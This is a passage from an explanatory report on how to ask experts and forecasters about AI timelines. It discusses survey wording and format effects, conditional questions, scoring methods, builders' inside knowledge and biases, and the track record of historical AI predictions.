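Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, differences between the respondents can't explain gaps this large. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only respondents to the task question were asked to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those who answered about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, most often one in computing and mathematics, their own field. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when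 they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

Or they may have overlooked the instruction and answered about adoption. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment. Language models drafted most of that review and researchers checked it, so the mistake is only weak evidence about how AI researchers read the question. An organiser could test these explanations by changing one feature at a time, for instance by asking about the four occupations before the task question as well.

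The combined date for every occupation may also hide a split among respondents. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data by fitting a curve over the years to each respondent's three answers. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of curves gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near one. Answers to the task question didn't split this way. Some respondents may have thought that a few occupations would never be automated, or respondents in the two clusters may have understood the question differently. The curves may also exaggerate the split, since they estimate probabilities for years that AI Impacts didn't ask about. If the split is real, the combined date of 2116 doesn't describe what most respondents believed.

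The format of the answer also affects the forecast. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. It gave the other half three dates and asked how likely the milestone was by each. In 2023 the people who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the people who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. Adamczewski shows the same effect in the raw answers. The median respondent who supplied years gave 20 years for a 50% chance, but the median among those who supplied probabilities was only a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years.

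Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Perhaps respondents treat whatever numbers they see as a hint about what is reasonable. Many of them probably made up their minds while filling in the form, since views worked out beforehand would have produced about the same answer in both formats. This is a reason not to put much weight on the exact year. Changes between rounds are more trustworthy because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same. The later of the two 2023 results was 34 years, still shorter than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

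Adamczewski recommends merging the task and occupation answers into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues for this partly because others have reported the task date far more widely than the occupation date, which makes the researchers seem to expect automation sooner than they do. This is a real problem, but if respondents understood the two questions differently, the merged date of 2073 does not refer to any particular event. A planner is better off seeing both dates next to the exact wording of the questions.

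Format can matter even more for very small probabilities. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) cites an earlier survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds and saw examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning. One of the panel's researchers replied that this is a problem with measuring low probabilities, not an ordinary wording effect. He may be right, but an organiser who asks about rare disasters still has to deal with the problem.

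### Nearer milestones and conditional questions

Nobody can check a forecast about 2060 until then, even if the question is well worded. An organiser can instead ask about events in the next few years that bear on the distant outcome, but has to find out which events those are. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for finding them. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events that shows how likely the distant outcome would be if each event happened and if it didn't.

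The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and named events that would change that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with clear rules for resolution. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would think extinction was if the event did or did not happen. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's "value of information", which depends on how far a forecaster expects to change their mind after learning the answer.

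A simplified version of the calculation, with invented numbers, shows why the most dramatic event may be a poor choice. Suppose a forecaster gives the distant outcome a 10% chance. She thinks event A has a 1% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 60%. To be consistent, she must give the outcome about 9.5% if A doesn't happen. She therefore expects her estimate to move by 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 1 percentage point. Event B has a 40% chance of happening. It would raise her estimate only to 16%, and if it doesn't happen, her estimate would fall to 6%. She expects a move of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 points, which makes B almost five times as informative as A.

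McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The popular questions were a fairly weak comparison, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them rather than questions that would inform forecasts of extinction in 2100.

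One of the best questions was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do any of several specific things, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Thresholds like this let strangers agree on the answer. But even the highest-scoring question reached only about 6% of the maximum possible value, so a planner shouldn't expect a few milestones to settle a question about the end of the century.

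The method is also expensive, and the researchers suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. Eight forecasters is a very small sample, and they had to judge small probabilities quickly. The superforecasters cared most about concrete harms, while the experts also cared about advanced capabilities and whether developers could make AI systems do what they intended. All the experts were very worried about AI and all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so the study can't show whether expertise or prior opinion explains the difference. Still, an organiser who wants both camps to change their minds should probably include milestones from each.

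An organiser can ask a conditional question without building a whole tree. In the METR exercise described earlier, superforecasters gave an 18% chance of a threefold acceleration if AI outdid human researchers on month-long projects, but only 8% without that condition, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A single forecaster who gave both answers could not consistently put the chance of the month-long milestone above 44%, because 0.44 × 18% is already about 8%. The organiser can also ask for the probability of the milestone and return any inconsistent answers to the forecasters.

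Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions about policy, because a government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening may still not know whether it can change that chance. The answers are easy to misread. Suppose experts give AI a higher chance of doing most office work by 2040 if the government doubles its research budget. They may think the money would help, or that governments spend more when AI is already advancing quickly. The organiser can rule out the second explanation by asking experts to imagine that a lottery decided the budget.

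### Scoring forecasts against other people's answers

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts instead of the outcome, which isn't known yet. The organiser divides the forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, asks everyone to predict the other group's median answer, and rewards those who come closest. The organiser can score the answers as soon as they come in, even for a question about 2060. Forecasters who believe that the other group has the same evidence and is trying to be accurate will usually do best by giving their honest estimate. Ezra Karger and co-workers described the method in 2021.

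The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement. A builder who has seen unpublished results and expects AGI in 2029, but thinks the other group will say 2045, should answer 2045 to score well. The organiser then misses the knowledge that was the reason for asking the builder. The method also doesn't penalise errors that both groups share, like the wind experts' underestimate of falling costs. It therefore suits generalists who all work from public evidence better than specialists with private knowledge.

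Another option is to let the panel decide later whether the event has happened. Under the standing panel's AGI question, AGI has arrived when most panelists agree that it has. A vote helps when an event is hard to define but fairly easy to recognise. But if the definition is loose, voters may disagree even about the present. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists. Another 24.3% expected it within two years. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. The survey was small, but a panel that split like this couldn't resolve a forecast to everyone's satisfaction.

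### The dispute over "rapid progress"

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked them to forecast what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of votes.

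Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If an election forecaster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 70% or 90%, but it is not 55%. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects about 86% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The average share is 0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. Because the institute scored forecasts by squared error, 35% is her best answer, even though she believes the chance of rapid progress is only 23%.

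By the same calculation, an expert with these expectations about the panel who answered 23% must have thought that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance. An expert who misread the question and gave his own probability would have meant 23%. The answers don't show how many people misread the question. At least one superforecaster on the panel said that he had, and others probably did too, since the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages.

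A forecast of a vote share can sometimes work as a probability. Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The true share will be close to 0% or 100%, so under squared-error scoring, a forecaster who gives an eruption a 51% chance does best by answering 51%, although Bouchard concludes that the answers would reveal nothing about probabilities. The institute's reading would therefore have been right if the panel were certain to vote unanimously and correctly and every respondent understood the scoring. Neither condition was likely to hold for a judgement as loose as which of three stories best fits the world.

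The institute asked in this way because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and without a vote there would be nothing to score. Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that asking a stubborn person to forecast what his peers will say is useful, because he can't simply repeat his own view. He added that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood, but replied that this question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and the one that many readers would quote.

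By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate but of little use to a planner, who wants to know about AI, not about a panel. titotal proposes a better solution, in which the organiser first asks each expert for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and then for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. Only the second answer can be scored, but the first shows what the expert believes.

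Bouchard also complained that no scenario described almost no progress, so the list may have nudged people towards expecting more. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true, and that "best matching" also covered slower progress than the scenario described. The list could still have nudged people, and the institute could measure this by giving a random half of the panel scenarios with less progress.

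### Asking specialists how far their field has come

The economist Robin Hanson prefers to ask AI specialists about the past. He would ask people who have spent about 20 years in one subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability the subfield has covered in that time. If a specialist in computer vision says 10%, and the pace stays the same, the remaining 90% will take another 180 years. He would repeat this for other subfields.

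Specialists answer about something they have watched happen in the area they know best, so they don't need to be good at forecasting or know about other parts of AI. The organiser extrapolates from their answers, so anyone can see the assumptions and change them. Comparing independent answers from several specialists in the same subfield also shows whether they have the same distance in mind.

But the result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. If progress starts at the same half a percentage point a year and its pace doubles every ten years, the remaining 90% takes about 38 years instead of 180. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023, most respondents said they had seen more progress in the second half of their time in their area than in the first. The median respondent had worked in the area for only five years, so the answers show a recent acceleration and not a 20-year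 trend, but they are a reason to doubt the 180-year figure.

The meaning of "10% of the distance to human ability" is also unclear, since the last tenth may be the hardest or may take little extra work. A general method from outside a subfield can overtake decades of specialised work, and no one could have predicted this from the specialists' slow progress. Hanson's question is therefore most useful as a check on direct forecasts. If an expert says that her field has come 10% of the way in 20 years but expects human-level AI in ten, the organiser should ask what she thinks is about to change.

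### Rewriting a bad question

Suppose the health ministry described at the beginning asks, "When will AI replace radiologists?" Some experts will take this as a question about accuracy and others as one about jobs. The question also doesn't specify a probability or a country, and it gives no way to tell when an answer is right. The ministry could ask four questions instead.

| Target | Question | Whom to ask | How it resolves |
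|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What is the chance that by the end of 2035 an AI system working alone will match the median of ten certified radiologists on 5,000 unpublished scans, at no greater cost per scan? | Builders, medical AI researchers, superforecasters | The national college of radiologists runs the test every year |
| Deployment | What share of CT and MRI scans in public hospitals in 2040 will get a final report without a doctor looking at the scan? | Hospital managers, regulators, health economists, superforecasters | Hospital records |
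| Effect | How many full-time radiologist posts will public hospitals fund in 2040, as a percentage of the number in 2026? | Labour and health economists, hospital managers, superforecasters | Payroll statistics |
| Early milestone | What is the chance that by the end of 2029 the national regulator will let an AI system issue final reports without a doctor? | Regulators, health lawyers, superforecasters | The regulator's public register |

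For the deployment and effect questions, the experts should give a low, a middle and a high figure. They can also answer the deployment question twice, first assuming that the regulator gives permission by 2029 and then assuming that it doesn't. If the two answers are far apart, the ministry can improve its forecast for 2040 in three years' time, when it knows whether permission was given. For the capability question, a random half of the experts can instead name the year by which the chance reaches 50%, so that the ministry can see how much the question's format affects the answers.

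The ministry also needs to say in advance who will settle a question if hospitals stop keeping the records or the college changes its test. Before sending the questions out, it can ask a few radiologists and engineers how each one would resolve if the deadline were today, and it should reword any question on which they disagree.

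## What the builders of current systems know and where their judgement is weak

Builders are the researchers and engineers who work on the most capable current AI systems. They are worth asking what AI will be able to do, because they know things about these systems that nobody else knows and their decisions will partly determine the answer. But planners often want to know about 2040 or later, and knowing today's systems well may not help much in predicting that far ahead.

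### What builders know that others don't

A company usually trains and tests a model for months before releasing it, so its researchers may know what it can do before the public does. They also see the experiments that failed, which companies have little reason to publish, and how much their own colleagues rely on AI. 80,000 Hours thinks the leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of systems. It expects progress to be slower than these leaders say, but perhaps only by a few years.

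Builders also know what their companies plan to spend. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so people who have seen the orders for chips and electricity can estimate fairly well how much computing power their company will have in 2028. Sarma and colleagues count investment among the few inputs with predictive value, because it reflects informed bets by people who stand to lose money. Builders know the obstacles too, such as a shortage of good training data or a type of error that more training hasn't removed.

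Builders also partly decide what happens. If a head of research says that her company will automate most of its research by 2028, she is describing a plan as well as making a forecast, and outsiders can only guess at the plan. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish progress by "grind" (hard work and money) from progress by "insight" (an unexpected new idea). They argue that people predict grind fairly well. Video-game companies, for example, often miss their release dates, but seldom by a huge margin. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Armstrong and Sotala add that managers estimate projects better when they aren't directly involved in them, so a builder may judge another team's schedule better than her own.

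If AGI needs only sustained work on known problems, builders know most of what there is to know about when it will arrive. If it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, their knowledge of budgets and known obstacles doesn't show when that idea will come. In either case, having inside information six months early helps a great deal with a question about next year but very little with one about 2045.

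### Two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when an expert's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often found a good plan without comparing alternatives. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he remained sure that he could tell who would do well even after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

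They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A nurse on a ward for newborn babies meets both conditions, because babies often show subtle signs before an infection becomes obvious, and she soon finds out whether she was right. A stock trader fails the first, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that reliably predicted it. More experience doesn't help the trader because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

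Kahneman and Klein did not discuss AI, but their conditions are easy to apply to it.

| What the builder forecasts | Is there a regular pattern to learn? | When does the builder find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of a larger version of a current model | Yes, mostly | Within weeks or months |
| What the company's systems will do in two or three years | Partly, since a new method can break the trend | After two or three years, so at most about 20 times in a career |
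| The date of AGI, if it is ten or more years away | Unknown, since it has no precedent | Too late to learn from |
| How much hospitals will use AI in 2040 | Partly, since hospitals have adopted other technologies | Years later, and hospital managers learn more from it than builders do |
| Employment in 2040 | Only weakly | Years later, and economists will still disagree about the cause |

The first row depends on "scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Sarma and colleagues note that these have held up fairly regularly so far. A builder who makes one forecast a month about a training run gets twelve results a year, while someone who forecasts ten years ahead gets about four in a forty-year career, and the technology may have changed completely by the second.

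Small errors also grow with the forecast horizon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one builder thinks a capability doubles every four months and another thinks it doubles every five. After a year their forecasts differ by a factor of about 1.5, and a few noisy measurements may not be enough to tell which is right. After ten years they differ by a factor of 64. Both builders may therefore have excellent judgement about next year's model but be of little help in forecasting 2036.

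Kahneman and Klein call this mixture of skill and weakness in one person "fractionated expertise", and consider it typical. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail. An organiser can't tell from an expert's confidence which judgements are skilled. People feel confident when their evidence fits together, even if there isn't much of it or it all comes from one source. This is a particular danger inside a company, where many colleagues have read the same internal results.

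People also tend to replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. When psychologists ask people to predict the final grades of a student who could read fluently at four, most predict grades as impressive as the early reading, although the two are only weakly related. A builder who has just watched AI take over most of her programming may do something similar when asked about every other occupation.

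People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed good at spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease. AI companies face a milder version of this problem. A company that expects larger language models to keep improving will spend its money on building them. Its staff then learn a lot about how well that approach works, but little about how well other approaches would have worked with the same money. Their experience may have prepared them badly if another approach leads to AGI or the current one stalls.

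Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and conclude that such forecasting is impossible. This seems too strong for technology, since some costs have followed steady trends for decades. Their two conditions also apply to intuition, not to every forecasting method. A builder who splits the problem into parts, uses data where it exists, and writes down the rest as assumptions relies less on intuition. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this, but found that surprisingly many people who had predicted a date for AI hadn't done it.

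### Social effects, money and reputation

In June 1972 ten men met at a villa on Lake Como to discuss what machine intelligence might do to society. Donald Michie, who ran the machine-intelligence department at Edinburgh University, organised the meeting. Powell (2023) reconstructs it from archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. Only one member, a banker, had no background in the field. The villa's director wrote afterwards that the group had badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

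They still produced a good list of dangers, which Powell considers significantly accurate. It included the loss of control over systems too complex to understand, new tools for tyrants, and cut-throat international competition in AI. People who build a technology can evidently think of ways it might go wrong. It is harder to say how likely each danger is and when it will come, because that depends on governments, employers and voters, whom AI researchers have no special training to predict.

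Powell also shows how money may have affected what the group discussed. In 1971 Michie planned a meeting about threats such as unemployment and military danger. By the time he set the final agenda, which also covered benefits, he knew that a government-backed report by the mathematician James Lighthill would soon steer funding away from his kind of research. Powell thinks the threat to his funding may explain why he added benefits, though the timing alone doesn't prove it, and benefits are a reasonable topic anyway. She calls the participants' claim that it was too early to speculate about social effects disingenuous, because they speculated freely at the meeting.

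Builders today have similar reasons to shade their forecasts. A company raising money gains if investors believe AGI is close. When the same company argues against a new safety law, it may gain if legislators believe dangerous systems are far away. An engineer with shares in the company may sincerely come to believe forecasts that raise their value, and one who thinks her employer is reckless may stress short timelines to get attention. Correcting every builder's date in the same direction would therefore be a mistake.

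Selection may also bias the forecasts of people who build AI. Those who expect AGI soon are more likely to take a job building it, so a company's staff could lean towards early dates even if nobody exaggerated. Anonymous surveys reduce the incentive to mislead, but they don't remove this bias, and requiring experts to declare their interests doesn't either.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Wilbur Wright

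Two stories about leading experts often come up in arguments about AI forecasts. In the first, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the next day's *Times* and, by his own later account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards while crossing a street. He applied for a patent in 1934, and in 1942 he was on the team that ran the first reactor.

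The newspaper report makes Rutherford look less foolish than the word "moonshine" does alone. He was talking about firing protons at atoms, and he was right that this is a poor way to produce energy. Szilard's idea used neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before. Rutherford had the crucial fact and the best equipment, but he still judged the whole problem by the method he knew. Szilard couldn't have given a reliable date either, because he didn't know which element would work until after chemists in Berlin had split uranium at the end of 1938. He was also a physicist, so the story doesn't support asking people outside the field.

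Wilbur Wright told the second story about himself. At a banquet in Paris in 1908, he said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. They had just had a disappointing season with a new glider, and he was probably extrapolating from that. The brothers flew in December 1903. His forecast was wrong even though he knew more about the obstacles than almost anyone and would help decide the outcome. He had no commercial reason to be pessimistic. But a large error made a better story, and he was recalling a private remark seven years later to an audience celebrating his success.

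People retell these two stories because a famous expert was badly wrong and events soon showed it. Few people remember the engineers who correctly predicted that some machine wouldn't work within twenty years. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post about old technology predictions, warns that people who don't choose past predictions systematically may study only those that were right or spectacularly wrong. The stories show that a leading builder can be far too pessimistic, even a few years before a breakthrough, but not that this happens often.

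### What early AI researchers expected

The best-known stories from early AI are about optimism. According to the proposal quoted in Dr. Dobb's, the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave the field its name, would have ten people spend two months on problems such as getting machines to use language. The organisers expected a significant advance on one or more of these problems, a more modest aim than solving AI in two months, which is how people sometimes describe the project.

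In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped to write one of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. A 1970 magazine article quoted him as saying it would take three to eight years, though he disputed the quotation.

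Both men had built programs that quickly learned to prove theorems and solve puzzles, so they had good feedback, but only on problems that suited computers. Later experience filled this gap. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, explains that every human is a grandmaster at moving around and handling objects, and therefore thinks these things are simple, but anyone who tries to program a robot soon learns otherwise. For a machine, he writes, going to the tobacconist and back is much harder than going to the Moon and back. Few people outside robotics laboratories would have known this in 1973, and an organiser needs builders to point out such obstacles.

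Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or close to machine intelligence, how many years it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. He thought there was no objective basis for a forecast and that one could only record opinions. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the 63 answers.

| Years until adult human intelligence | Respondents |
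|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

Only 17 of the 63 (27%) expected it within twenty years, as Simon had. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that respondents in almost all later surveys gave a shorter wait, usually 30 to 40 years. The scale was coarse, so someone who thought 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. Even so, most AI researchers of the early 1970s seem to have been much more cautious than the famous quotations suggest.

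If human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, then 37 of the poll's 63 respondents expected it too soon, including the 20 who answered 50 years. The other 26 avoided that error by choosing an answer with no upper limit. Still, a planner in 1973 would have done far better to rely on the poll than on Simon. Sotala suggests this is because people who volunteer predictions tend to be more optimistic than their colleagues, though he admits that one poll is thin evidence for it.

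### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala used a much larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers had found for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author had given a range. He and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions they took to be from experts with the 33 from non-experts.

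The experts' predicted dates for AI varied widely, often differing by 50 years. Of the 62 experts, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed similarly. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped. One explanation they discuss for the cluster is that a date about twenty years away suits researchers, because it is near enough to make their work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their careers.

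Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had arrived at their predictions. The entry "expert authority" meant that a prediction was based on an expert's unexplained judgement, but the pair had apparently read it as a label for experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared in both groups. They classed the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert and Brad Darrach, the journalist who had quoted Minsky in a magazine article, as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error.

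Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the type of person who made them, this time using a wider window of 10 to 25 years away. That window contained 54% of the predictions by AGI researchers, 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers, and 13% of those by everyone else. The groups were small, but their predictions appear to differ.

The cluster is also weaker evidence of bad judgement than it seems. Some of it may come from the way Armstrong chose the years, since taking the midpoint of "within 40 years" gives 20 years. A forecaster can also reasonably keep predicting the same distance. Suppose she believes that AI needs one breakthrough, which has a 3.4% chance of happening in any year. The chance that it comes within 20 years is then 1 − 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. If it hasn't come by then, the chance for the next 20 years is still about 50%. After 60 years, though,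 she should start to doubt the 3.4%, because at that rate there was only a one-in-eight chance of waiting so long.

AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, and added some missing predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the resulting 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The AGI researchers of that time resemble today's builders in that they were trying to create general AI themselves. They may have known more than their colleagues, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed soon. The data can't separate these explanations, because they cover only 13 AGI researchers and 16 others, and the outcome isn't known yet.

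In the same dataset, dates from public statements were roughly a decade earlier than dates that similar groups gave in surveys, although about half of the comparisons showed no clear difference. AI Impacts had expected a gap, because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. A planner who collects dates from interviews and speeches should therefore expect earlier dates than the same profession would give in a survey. The evidence does not support the claim that AI researchers predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. Armstrong and Sotala found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and the predicted wait.

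*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) again judged experts' dates for AI to be unreliable, but it used the same collection of predictions, so it isn't independent confirmation. Armstrong and Sotala gave a better reason for doubt before they looked at any data, so a mislabelled column doesn't affect it. Experts do badly at tasks that are unique and give no feedback, and predicting the date of human-level AI is such a task.

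### If AI research becomes automated inside companies

Everything so far suggests asking builders about the short run and other people about the long run, but this division could fail if AI systems take over AI research. Progress might then speed up so much that the next few years determine the following decades. In that case, the answer to a question about 2040 would depend mainly on what is happening inside a few companies now, and their staff might be the only people with the relevant information.

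Sarma and colleagues accept much of this. They think that the automation of AI research is the most relevant early sign of a rapid jump in capability, that the companies are best placed to track it, and that outsiders' guesses will be far less reliable. They also expect companies to be reluctant to share their measurements, because these could help competitors or attract regulators.

A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why outsiders have such difficulty. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of research work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

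1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/10].

If *s*, the share of the work that AI does, is 50%, research goes 1.8 times as fast, and if it is 95%, research goes 6.9 times as fast. Someone who only knows that AI does "most" of the work can't tell these two cases apart. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI said that a model it released in February 2026 was instrumental in creating itself. That description could fit either case, and it also helps OpenAI promote the model.

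Builders have essential information, but that doesn't make them the best people to turn it into a forecast. People inside one company can read the same data differently, and Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. No one has seen research automate itself before, either. Kahneman and Klein mention experienced firefighters who faced a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding. They were skilled, but they had had no chance to learn how such a building behaves. AI builders might be in the same position if progress suddenly accelerated.

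Forecasters can also use what builders know without relying on builders' predictions. If an independent evaluator measured how fast research was moving inside a company and published the result, outside forecasters could use it and others could dispute what it meant. A government may therefore gain more from persuading companies to share such measurements regularly than from asking their employees when they expect AGI. If the companies refuse, builders' own forecasts become more valuable, because the information may not get out any other way.

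### Which questions to put to builders

Builders are the first people to ask about the next year or so. They can say what systems now in training are likely to do, how much computing power their company will have, and which weaknesses have persisted despite repeated attempts to fix them. Their main limitation on these questions is that each knows only one company well, so it helps to ask people at several.

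The builders of current systems are probably still the best source on capability about two to five years ahead, but at that range their forecasts begin to depend on ideas nobody has had yet and money nobody has committed. It helps to ask them how much of the progress they expect comes from work already under way. People without a stake in the company should consider the same question, especially if the builder is forecasting the success of her own project.

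If a builder predicts that AGI is ten or more years away, her date deserves no special weight just because she is a builder. Her views on the mechanism may still be valuable, such as which obstacle she considers hardest and what result would change her mind. A builder who says that AGI will come within two years is an exception, because she is making a short-range forecast even if the question was about 2040. The organiser should ask her what she has seen. Simon and Minsky gave much more distant dates, so we can infer little about such a claim from their failures. The claim could still be wrong, but we will soon be able to check it.

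At any time horizon, questions about employment, regulation or change in hospitals should still go to other experts, and builders should supply only the assumption about what AI will be able to do.

Builders may also know things that they can't easily put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could often tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but who at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. An organiser could likewise ask builders about the last few times a model surprised them, what they had expected, and what they noticed first.

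## How builders, other experts and generalist forecasters have scored

The best evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from world politics. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in which research teams competed to give accurate probabilities for events such as a change of government. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Each year they named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. Most of them did well again the next year, so luck alone can't explain their scores.

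The project also found ways to improve a group's forecasts, including using diverse teams and giving extra weight to the best individuals, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Tetlock. *Value of Precision* (2017), which uses data from a large geopolitical tournament, reports that exact probabilities were consistently more accurate than the vaguer terms in official guidance for intelligence analysts. This advantage extended beyond the shortest-range questions, but almost every question in the project resolved within about a year.

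### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had asked much longer-range questions before that tournament. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same kind of question and added 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions would break away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last outcomes became known in 2022.

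People counted as specialists if they had spent a good part of their careers on the subject or, in 1997, had written about it. There were 15 nuclear specialists across the two years and nine border specialists. The others were well-educated generalists who had not been selected for their forecasting record. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better. The last column shows the score for giving every case a probability equal to the share of cases that changed. This is a demanding baseline because nobody could have known that share in advance.

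| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | True base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

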